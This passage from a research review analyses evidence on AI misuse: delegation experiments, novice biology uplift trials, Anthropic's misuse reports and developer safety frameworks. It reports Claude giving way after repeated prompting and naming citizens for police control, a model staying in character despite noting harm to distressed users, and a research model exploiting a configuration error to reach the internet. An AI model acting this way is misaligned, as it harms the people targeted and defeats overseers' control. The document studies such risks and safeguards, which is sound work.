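The tax experiment and the second die-roll experiment are replications by the original team, and independent replications would be more convincing. Delegation also doesn't always make people behave worse. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review of research on people and AI, cites a 2022 experiment by Fernández Domingos and others in which handing decisions to artificial agents encouraged cooperation. Members of a group had to contribute enough to avert a loss they would all share. People may delegate more generously when they set a policy in advance for a common problem than when they could gain privately from a lie.

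In both the die-roll and the tax experiments that used written instructions, 74 per cent of participants said they would rather do the task themselves next time than delegate it. But when participants in a supplementary experiment chose an agent based on its past reports, they preferred dishonest agents, and they chose fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest people. If real customers behave the same way, a developer whose agent refuses to cheat could lose business to one whose agent complies.

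### Novices in a real laboratory

A person's willingness to do serious harm matters less if they lack the skill. By early 2025, AI models seemed able to supply some of that skill in biology, at least on tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far of whether beginners can use help from LLMs at a laboratory bench. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them access to a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together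 modelled the stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

The trial randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. All participants received four hours of training in how to use chatbots and no technical help from the staff. The models ran without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, so the trial measured what the models could contribute rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. The people who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

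Hong and colleagues decided in advance that the main outcome would be completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) completed all three. The difference was not statistically significant.

AI may still have had an effect that the trial could not detect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, and a panel of experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent. With only nine successes in total, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

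The other outcomes mostly favoured AI. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was significant among all 153 participants. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group. People with AI also finished that task about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

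Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference in growing cells was statistically significant, at 79.7 per cent against 62.5. This result deserves some caution because the test checked only for a benefit, not harm, it was one of many comparisons, and excluding people who dropped out can unbalance groups that were equal at the start.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success in a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Active Site, which ran the trial, likewise reports a positive but not statistically significant trend in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* The most likely interpretation is that AI helped modestly, and the trial makes a very large benefit improbable for the models and users tested.

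Participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and their belief that the models were helping declined over the eight weeks. Heavier users did no better at growing cells. Participants with and without AI both named YouTube as their most useful resource, which fits the idea that people learn manual skills better from watching than from reading.

### How much of the failure was bad advice

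The result seemed to support the view that tacit knowledge protects against untrained attackers, but the details support it less clearly. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard because it relies on sterile technique and a practised eye, but over half of the people without AI managed it. Many more participants failed at a task that included a lot of computer work.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the conversations and laboratory notebooks from that task. Participants had to choose the right materials and method before starting any hands-on work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly because they had requested the right materials, among others. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right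 materials and a workable method in their final attempt. Twelve people in the AI group succeeded.

The success rate for the manual part of the task was therefore 12 in 29, or 41 per cent, rather than 12 in 56, or 21 per cent. Some failures came from mistakes on paper, and the models had often given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

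The higher figure may be too optimistic, because the 29 participants who chose correctly were perhaps also the more able ones. No one has shown that those who chose incorrectly would have succeeded in the lab with better advice. But the analysis weakens the argument that only a lack of manual skill held the novices back, and it gives a specific reason to expect a larger effect if the trial is repeated with newer models.

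A larger effect in the laboratory may not raise the danger of an attack by the same proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. These forecasts are judgements rather than measurements, although they moved closer together once the forecasters had seen the trial's results and each other's answers.

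### Tests on computers and on paper

AI helps novices far more when the whole task takes place on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a trial in which novices worked through eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). Scores from experts using only the internet were available for four of the sets, and the novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them.

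The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. This suggests that uplift could grow as people get better at using the models or let them do more of the work.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares this trial with Hong's and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. That is plausible, but the trials differed in their tasks, participants and measures of success, so the gap between 4.16 and 1.4 does not measure only the difference between digital and physical work. Rodriguez and colleagues' findings also make the distinction less clear, because a laboratory project includes digital steps that can determine whether the rest succeeds.

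Developers have mostly tested whether AI helps people write a plan. This is cheaper and safer than laboratory work, but it doesn't test whether people can carry out the plan, which is where plans often fail. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI developers, credited only Anthropic with a trial of this kind. However, OpenAI had already published the planning trial that Walsh used for his risk estimate. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

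*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) collects the results of this and other trials. It lists an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4. A 2024 trial by Anthropic with 30 experts found no significant uplift from the older Claude 3. Two small laboratory studies from 2025 were inconclusive. Anthropic's study of eight people found no evidence of uplift, while the results of a pilot with ten people tended to favour AI.

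With groups this small, a ratio such as 2.53 depends heavily on who happened to be in each group. A ratio also doesn't show the starting score. If plans' scores rise from 10 to 25 out of 100, the uplift is 2.5 times, but the plans may still be useless.

Later tests therefore count the mistakes that would make a plan fail. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives figures from a trial in which participants wrote plans for a demanding virology task. Those using Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, and those using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 made 6.6. No participant produced a complete protocol. In a second trial, on catastrophic scenarios, the graders found no plan that was both much improved by AI and likely to succeed. The models are getting more useful by this measure, but a single critical error can ruin a project. The fall from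 6.6 to 4.3 may therefore make no practical difference, though a further fall to zero would make a large one.

The comparison group in such trials also affects what a null result means. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that compared an early version of Beam with Kimi K3, another company's model, in helping novices plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Reflection, which develops Beam, chose this comparison to estimate the marginal risk of releasing its model. The results were not statistically significant. Even a large trial with the same result would have shown only that Beam was about as helpful as Kimi K3, which could itself be more helpful than the internet. Reflection acknowledges that the study was small, covered one virus and involved no laboratory work, and it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

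Anthropic's judgement about its recent models is more worrying than the trial results might suggest. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, concludes that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It places Mythos 5.1 below a higher threshold, at which AI could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. This does not contradict the results of Hong and colleagues, who tested models more than a year older. But nobody has published a laboratory trial of comparable size with models of this generation, so Anthropic's conclusion depends on written tests and expert judgement.

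### People and time that the trials leave out

Researchers cannot recruit murderers for these experiments. The participants in Hong's trial wanted hourly pay and a bonus, and some would probably have given up where a fanatic would have kept going. A determined attacker might also be more careful, or too unstable to finish anything. The effect of AI on such people could be larger or smaller than its effect on undergraduates.

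The trial made some things easier than they would be for an attacker. Participants had a stocked laboratory, did not need to hide, and attempted simplified tasks that they never had to combine into one project. Other conditions were harder. Participants could not study the tasks between sessions, ask an expert or work together, and even someone who attended every session had only 156 hours, while Aum Shinrikyo had years. Someone who fails in eight weeks with an AI might succeed in a year. Participants with AI got further through the steps, which makes that a real possibility but is not evidence that they would have finished.

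Group attacks are a larger gap, since organisations ran nearly all the historical programmes. A group can give each task to its best member for it, so its members' average performance matters less than the best performance on each task. Secrecy, fear and flattery can also hinder a group, as they did Aum. An AI might help a group plan and share knowledge, but none of these trials studied a team with a common goal, a leader and something to hide.

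The same gap affects the experiments on competition and delegation. A decision to cut corners at a company usually passes through managers, engineers and lawyers, any of whom might object or assume somebody else will. A volunteer playing a company decides alone in a few seconds, for a small payment and with no colleagues to face afterwards. The experiments can show that a rival's behaviour or the design of an interface might sway a person's choice, but not how often an organisation would stop that person or push them further.

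Laboratory trials also take so long that their results describe models people have already replaced. Hong's participants finished in August 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026. By November, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). Fable, the version for the general public, has strong biology safeguards, while Mythos is for approved organisations. A new trial without safeguards would measure the danger from an approved user who turned out to be malicious, or from someone who got round the restrictions. It would have to include experienced biologists to cover the most likely insiders, but the large laboratory trial admitted only people with at most two weeks of practice in the relevant techniques.

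## Records of misuse on deployed AI systems

A company that runs an AI model can observe real offenders instead of volunteers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is the fullest account so far. It covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation (training one model on another's answers).

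The offenders used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Only one case, which concerned distillation, involved the more capable Fable or Mythos models. Strong safeguards may explain this, but Fable also came out partway through the period, and the general public cannot use Mythos.

### Money

Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it, used Claude in a series of break-ins. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. In another breach, they went from first access to bulk theft within hours. They often did not understand the systems they had entered, and let Claude handle the details.

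A Chinese app studio used Claude to run most of the "people" on more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. During two weeks in April 2026, over 4,700 AI characters talked to at least 25,000 users, who paid to keep the conversations going. The studio also hired real people, about one for every three AI characters, for tasks such as live video calls. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play to the model, making this a large-scale example of the missing context that Narayanan and Kapoor described. But missing context doesn't explain every case. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, including some with users who were seriously ill or distressed, the model noted the harm in its reasoning and stayed in character anyway.

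Anthropic also accuses rival developers of misuse. It says seven Chinese laboratories copied Claude's abilities through distillation, and attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. Anthropic competes with these companies, so copying damages its business whether or not it endangers anyone else. But Anthropic also considers copying a safety concern, because a model trained this way can gain dangerous abilities without Claude's safeguards.

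One of the laboratories, Zhipu, tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills but gave up because the safeguards made the results poor. It then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which Zhipu's staff thought were less well protected. The safeguards worked, but partly by diverting the copying to a competitor's model.

### Espionage

A group with apparent links to Russian state espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole technical material from drone manufacturers. It used AI for much of the work of building its tools and sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. A Chinese-speaking group, two of whose members were undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations, including several foreign government agencies. Its AI agents kept looking for flaws in security products while the operators were away.

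In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, attacked European political parties, news media and think tanks in much the same way as these two groups. The activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets and published a searchable database of people connected with a political movement. Investigators used to treat an operation's skill and scale as a clue to whether a state was behind it. Anthropic concludes that this clue is no longer reliable, since spies, criminals and a lone activist all ran similar campaigns against many victims at once. A government that still relies on it could wrongly blame a foreign state for an attack by one person.

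This would mean, in the risk chain for misuse, that lone individuals now succeed at something closer to the rate of states. The evidence for a change of that size is incomplete. Anthropic estimated how much AI helped from what such campaigns used to require, and did not compare similar attackers with and without it. None of the operations depended on a wholly new technique. People still chose the targets and decided what to do with the proceeds, and in several of the most serious breaches a person directed every step.

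### Political control

Some governments, or contractors working for them, used Claude to watch their own citizens and their critics abroad. In Mali, a single consultant used it to build the state intelligence service a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. The platform can produce a dossier on any phone number, and the consultant had the warrant requirement removed from that feature. Anthropic closed the account, which ended Claude's help with the engineering, but the platform runs on models installed in Mali and was unaffected.

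The safeguards worked inconsistently in these cases. Two Iranian security units found that Claude refused explicit requests to profile people but often helped them write surveillance software. In China, a user linked to a police academy asked for a report on potential sources of unrest. Claude refused at first, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for the authorities to control. Missing context may explain some of the Iranian failures, since software can have many uses, but not the Chinese one, where the purpose was plain.

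For states that already have the data and the will to use it, AI mainly adds labour. One Chinese office that monitors religious groups was producing thousands of investigations a month, work that had once occupied many teams of analysts. In Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), researchers gave models simulated social media posts and asked them to work out which accounts belonged to the same person. A typical sample was about 37,000 words long and would take an analyst two and a half hours just to read. Claude Mythos Preview delivered its full assessment in 11 minutes. The researchers point out that the cost of searching protects many people from being tracked, since much of the information is already public or for sale. Lowering that cost therefore exposes people whom nobody would previously have paid an analyst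 to follow.

### Propaganda

Anthropic describes nine influence operations and rates the reach of eight on a six-step scale, where one means that the material stayed within a single community. A Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic, which broadcast its material daily on a local radio station, rated highest, at four. Three operations rated three, three rated two and one rated one. Most of the operations other than the Russian-run one attracted few real readers. AI had made the material easy to write, but propagandists still struggled to find an audience unless they already had a broadcaster.

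The low ratings may understate the harm from this use. Anthropic can detect a campaign while its organisers are still writing the material, so some operations might have grown if it had not intervened. It also cannot see where the material goes after publication and relies on journalists and other companies to find out.

Several of the operators worked for money rather than politics. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and took opposing political positions, apparently to suit whoever was paying. In Kenya, somebody used the same procedure to produce batches of 50 posts praising a minister and to advertise shops. An operator's motive can therefore be quite different from that of the client, whom the AI company may never identify.

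### Weapons

Anthropic also reports six cases of work connected with conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz concludes from the context that the Yemeni group was the Houthi militia. The group used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket. Its test launch apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. In Russia, a small freelance team worked on a swarm of drones that could select targets, including people, and attack them without human approval. Eight of the nine accounts that Anthropic linked to the team were used only for ordinary freelance work.

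The weapon builders already had engineering knowledge and access to hardware, and they used Claude mostly in place of programmers. Laboratory trials with novices measure a different kind of help. The builders' use of Claude supports the suggestion that AI may be most useful to people who are already skilled.

Whether this work counts as misuse depends on who is judging. American defence agencies have used Claude under looser terms than the public gets, and a Chinese engineer who designs a defence against torpedoes probably sees the job much as an American counterpart would. Anthropic did not have to settle the question, because its public terms forbid weapons development and it does not offer Claude in China or Russia.

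### The chikungunya application

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, sometimes for months. They wanted to make the virus spread more easily and escape the immune system better. Such work can help scientists develop vaccines and treatments, but it can also make a virus more dangerous.

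The application gave the impression that civilian researchers would do the work, but the proposed site was a military research institute, which led Anthropic to investigate further. The request had come through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Many were virologists, and they had ties to various civilian and military institutions.

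Anthropic could not determine whether the research had a legitimate purpose. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the results into a weapon, but that gain-of-function research at a military institution was concerning. Anthropic closed the accounts and informed governments and other AI companies. It has withheld the names of the scientists, institutions and countries, and does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

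The platform's operator returned within days. Requests that Claude would have refused now went to other companies' models. The chikungunya research continued despite the account closures and the classifier, which had stopped one piece of assistance, and Claude helped edit the write-ups.

Anthropic published four other biological cases, in which its safeguards had different effects:

| Research | Help from Claude | Effect of the biology classifier |
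|---|---|---|
| Bird flu that could spread among mammals | Planning, data analysis and editing | Restricted the researcher to older, weaker models |
| Viruses related to smallpox | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Did not block it, because the stated aim was to weaken a virus |
| Animal venoms | Helped build a catalogue of toxins and a program to improve them | Mostly did not intervene |
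| Bacterial and other toxins | Computer redesign and progress reports | Mostly did not intervene |

The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic estimates that the models gave limited, mostly clerical help, and much less than its stronger models would have. The two toxin projects had largely medical aims, such as new painkillers, though the same methods could produce poisons. The projects mostly passed the classifier because Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from making known weapons, and these users were trained scientists working on new compounds.

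### Deciding when intent is hidden

A safeguard that screens such an application has to allow or block it without information about its purpose. Asking the user may not be enough, because even an honest user may not know the purpose. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, where many Soviet scientists believed they were doing basic or defensive research because nobody had told them the programme's real aim.

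The remaining clues are circumstantial, such as the institution, the funder, or an effort to hide the user's location. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 virologists ask for help with grant applications, and ten of the applications are for projects that serve a weapons programme. Eight of those ten mention a military institute, as do 50 of the 990 legitimate ones. Refusing every application that mentions one would stop eight dangerous requests, miss two and turn away 50 legitimate scientists. The rule would also have excluded applications naming Bruce Ivins's Army institute, although it develops vaccines.

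This rule passes the test for refusing a whole class of requests if refusing a dangerous application prevents more than about six times the harm that a wrong refusal causes. Refusals involving a virus that could start a pandemic seem to meet that condition easily, unless the weapons programme can get the same help from another model the next day. In that case the refusal may prevent almost no harm, while the 50 legitimate scientists, particularly those who don't look for a way round the rules, still lose time on vaccines or treatments.

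A wrong approval also does less harm in some cases than in others. An experienced virologist gains little from having a paragraph polished but might gain a lot from a model suggesting the next experiment. This is a reason to make approval depend on the kind of help requested, as Anthropic did in effect when its classifier left the bird flu researcher with only weaker models.

In all five cases, the users had evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions, so the company could close their accounts for that reason alone. The choice will be harder when a scientist at a military laboratory in a permitted country openly submits the same application. Anthropic thinks the answer is to verify users and reserve the most advanced biological help for approved ones, a form of restricted release.

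Andrew Weber, a former US assistant defence secretary who reviewed Anthropic's findings before publication, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. That goes further than the evidence, which establishes that the scientists hid their activities but not that they were making weapons. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* advises against both dismissing the findings and overreacting to them, and describes Anthropic's detection and disruption of the activity as encouraging. The advice is sensible, but the chikungunya case is a poor example of disruption because the operator returned within days.

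### Other companies and outside investigators

Other companies' findings overlap with Anthropic's. In July 2026, Microsoft published an account of methods that the Russian espionage group used. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation through a tip from OpenAI about a repeat offender on OpenAI's service. OpenAI has drawn attention to unauthorised distillation since early 2025, and Google published findings on it in 2026. The dating-app studio used several companies' models for different jobs, so no single developer could have seen the whole business from its own records.

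These overlaps are good evidence that the operations existed and that the offenders include states, criminals and commercial rivals. They are weaker evidence of how much AI helped, because the companies were often looking at the same people and none had a comparison group. Reports usually describe familiar activities done faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale. CSIS expects much the same for terrorism, with AI's effect being "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

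Terrorists are nearly absent from Anthropic's cases, except perhaps for the Yemeni group, which some governments classify as terrorist. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, interviewed former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram in 2025 and early 2026. They told her that the group had begun using AI years earlier, and she reports in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) that AI has become part of both combat and daily operations. Interviews can uncover use that no company noticed, but former fighters may misremember or exaggerate, and they cannot easily judge how the group would have fared without AI.

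*Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats*, from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, argues that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, reliable and adaptable tools to sophisticated ones. A chatbot on a phone is now cheap and easy to adapt, so this preference is a stronger reason to doubt that terrorists will use exotic weapons than to doubt that they will plan ordinary attacks better.

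According to Juelich, the US Government Accountability Office reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked for them. In Goldstein and Sastry's three-stage framework, this finding establishes plausibility, while the Boko Haram interviews concern observed use. Neither measures how much better an attacker performs with a chatbot than with a search engine.

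### What the cases leave out

Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and new, and says they are not typical, so they do not show how common any kind of misuse is. If they include several times as many influence operations as frauds, this may mean only that the influence operations were more varied, since a thousand similar frauds might be covered in one paragraph.

The rate of misuse also cannot be calculated, because Anthropic does not give the number of accounts it examined, the share it closed for misuse or an estimate of how many offenders it missed. The closest figure comes from a 30-day search of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversaries, which found about 35 research efforts in biology, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic says only that "some" of these efforts had worrying potential.

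The offenders a company catches are probably more careless than those it misses. Iranian propagandists hid their location but repeatedly mentioned their employers and job titles in conversation, and one of the Chinese users disclosed a government post. Anthropic observes that people who openly state a harmful purpose tend to be less sophisticated. Its cases may therefore underrepresent the most capable offenders, who are also likely to do the most damage.

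A company that reports on its own product has mixed incentives. Anthropic benefits from appearing vigilant, and its accusations of copying are aimed at competitors. But it also published facts that reflect badly on it, including a case where Claude refused at first but complied after further prompting, and a surveillance operation that Claude assisted over many sessions without any intervention. These admissions make the individual cases more believable, though they cannot make up for the missing totals. In a few cases, outsiders had independently reached similar conclusions. In 2023, for instance, journalists at Forbidden Stories had described a surveillance product that closely matches one Anthropic found a customer building.

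The largest gap in these records is for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. War on the Rocks (2026) notes that freely available models generally receive less scrutiny than large laboratories' models. The Malian platform runs on private copies, which developers cannot monitor. A Chinese researcher who built software for choosing military targets used a private model alongside Claude.

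Some evidence about other companies' users reached Anthropic by accident. Anthropic says that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, secretly passed customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. One user, probably linked to the Chinese military, asked for an analysis of surveillance footage of one person, thinking the request was going to a Chinese model. Anthropic would not have known about these requests if Moonshot had used its own models to answer them.

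How much this gap matters depends on how far open-weight models lag behind. In Anthropic's tests of simulated drone software, Claude Opus 5 hit the target in 20 per cent of 540 launches, compared with 1.6 per cent for Kimi K3, an open-weight model. The difference was much smaller when models had to work out where people lived from a week of their posts. Half of Kimi K3's guesses were within about 26 kilometres, compared with 20 kilometres for the best Claude model. An open-weight model is therefore nearly as useful for tracking a critic but much less useful for building a drone, though the next open-weight model may change that.

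### Predicting the first major attack

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to an AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack. In a pre-mortem, analysts imagine that something has gone badly wrong and work back to the causes. The paper outlines two hypothetical attacks and ends with nine falsifiable predictions.

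Anthropic's cases illustrate choices by developers, distributors and governments that could affect misuse. Developers decide how long to keep selling older models with weaker safeguards, like those the bird flu researcher used. Distributors, which pass models on to customers, decide whether to check who those customers are and keep records that would reveal misuse. Governments decide how strictly to regulate both, and some run the laboratories and security services that appear in the cases. An attack might require bad choices by several of these parties, in which case any one of them could have prevented it by choosing differently.

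The study defines a major attack as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over a billion dollars in damage. Its lead author, the computer scientist Stephen Casper, explained this definition in a Harvard Gazette interview, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026). The thresholds resemble those that some AI laws use for critical incidents. They make it fairly easy to tell whether a major attack has taken place, but investigators would still have to establish that AI contributed to it, which could be difficult if the attackers had used a private copy of a model and destroyed it.

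Casper told Pazzanese that such an attack will probably cause harm through biology, chemistry or computer systems, the areas that companies and government institutes already test. Casper also said that the model used will probably be either open-weight or closed but poorly safeguarded.

The second prediction rules out only a well-safeguarded closed model, and it would be hard to prove wrong because almost any model that had helped the attackers would look poorly safeguarded after a disaster. To test the prediction fairly, somebody would have to rank the safeguards of the leading models in advance, perhaps with a common test like the one in July 2026. The prediction would then fail if the first major attack involved one of the top-ranked models.

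## What AI developers' safety plans assume about people

Decisions that AI developers are making now will partly determine whether the first major attack involves a poorly safeguarded model. Developers announce many of these decisions in their safety frameworks. A framework is good evidence of which threats a company has prepared for, but weaker evidence of how the company will behave under pressure, because it can change its own rules.

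### The frameworks in force

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from 2025, and OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026 after its Astra model came close to the top threshold for cybersecurity, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

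The 2025 text commits OpenAI to halt development of a model that reaches that threshold, called "Critical", until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 1 September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had crossed the threshold and needed stronger protection. Continuing to develop Astra complied with the rule if OpenAI had specified those safeguards by then. But OpenAI itself defines the threshold, judges whether a model has reached it and decides which safeguards are adequate.

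OpenAI described its newer practices in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It also has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* that covers its duties under laws such as the European Union's AI Act. A commentary on Google's latest version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the stricter security as an improvement but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

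The companies plan for the four parties as follows:

| Party | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile users | Filters, monitoring and restricted access, with a higher standard for more capable models | Refusals, monitoring, or access only for trusted people | Security against well-resourced groups other than states |
| Insiders | Logs of critical development work, which AI checks for suspicious behaviour | Monitoring of all internal use that involves tools | Security measures against insider threats |
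| Rivals | May proceed partly because rivals pose similar risks, if it explains why | May relax safeguards if a rival's are weaker, under three conditions | In 2025, said its own adoption of the protocols might depend on other developers |
| Governments | Possible attackers and future regulators | Advisers on nuclear risk and future regulators | In 2025, planned to warn authorities about models that posed serious unmitigated risks |

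### Hostile users

None of the three companies assumes that all its users are honest. Anthropic assumes better-resourced attackers as models improve. For a model that could help make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers guard against individuals and fairly small teams. If the model could replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons, the expected attacker is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. Once AI can automate the work of top research teams, the safeguards should hold even against users backed by the most powerful states.

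OpenAI also plans for skilled attackers. To estimate what they could get from a model, it tests dangerous capabilities on a version that almost never refuses, using the best available tools. It treats the result as a minimum because people may later find better ways to use the same model.

A developer at OpenAI can argue in three ways that hostile users will not cause severe harm: the model resists their attempts to get help, monitoring stops them in time, or the people with access will not misuse it. The third argument is the benign-use assumption stated as a claim that needs evidence. Checks on a customer's identity, employer and past work could supply some of that evidence, but they would also have cleared Bruce Ivins, a respected government scientist who had passed a similar check to get his security clearance.

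The argument from monitoring has a different weakness, which is that monitoring works best when harm builds up gradually. If a fraud needs thousands of messages, the developer can close the account before most of the damage is done. Monitoring works less well if a single answer supplies the missing step in making a poison, because the user already has the answer by the time monitoring detects the misuse and the developer closes the account.

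### Staff and owners

Anthropic goes furthest in treating its own people as a possible threat. It recommends that developers whose AI can automate research prevent even malicious employees with the highest level of access from getting significant help from it in causing a catastrophe. This includes limits on everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". Employees often have less restricted versions of a model than the public does, so safeguards built for customers may not cover them.

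However, this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to meet it alone. It does plan to keep records of all critical development work and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or other AI systems. Such a system could catch an engineer who secretly copies a model. It would be less effective against an executive with the authority to change the monitor, unless somebody else can see the change and object.

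The chief executive also has a large part in deciding whether Anthropic's models are safe enough. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether its assessment is adequate. They then send the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can appoint directors. Those two bodies have to approve it only when the risks from other companies' models play a major part in the decision to go ahead.

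Anthropic has added several checks on these decisions. At least 200 employees see the full report, which makes it harder for a few managers to hide a problem. Staff can report violations anonymously, and a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer also goes to a board member. These checks still rely on employees willing to object and directors willing to overrule a chief executive.

Outside scrutiny is narrower. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a review of whether it followed its main procedures, but not of whether the resulting decisions were safe. It must get a full external review of a risk report if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a public or private review of all or part of a report. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. They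 can publish their disagreements with it but can't stop a release.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends whether to release a model. The company's leaders can reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI acknowledges that models at the Critical level will need protection from malicious people inside the company as well as outside it.

Most of the practices OpenAI announced in November target the model itself. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI trains its models without live internet access and has teams of models try to break out of their isolated environments. If a research model reaches the internet, the system automatically alerts security staff and pauses the work. A "Control Room" can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The most capable research models also stop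 if the Control Room becomes unavailable, so a saboteur could not free them by switching it off.

The automatic pause matters because it does not depend on a manager who may have a reason to wait. In other situations somebody has to order the pause, and there is some evidence that OpenAI's managers will. They paused training and evaluation of the most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and they held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet safety standards. OpenAI admits that its demands for evidence slow releases. Its new monitoring also adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead, as Constantin reported, which a company in a close race would be tempted to cut.

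OpenAI wants to go further and require a structured safety document before anyone continues a large reinforcement learning run. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, calls full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, an "aspirational north star". Writing a safety case would require people to state their assumptions about staff, though those people would probably still be staff themselves.

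### When a rival is less careful

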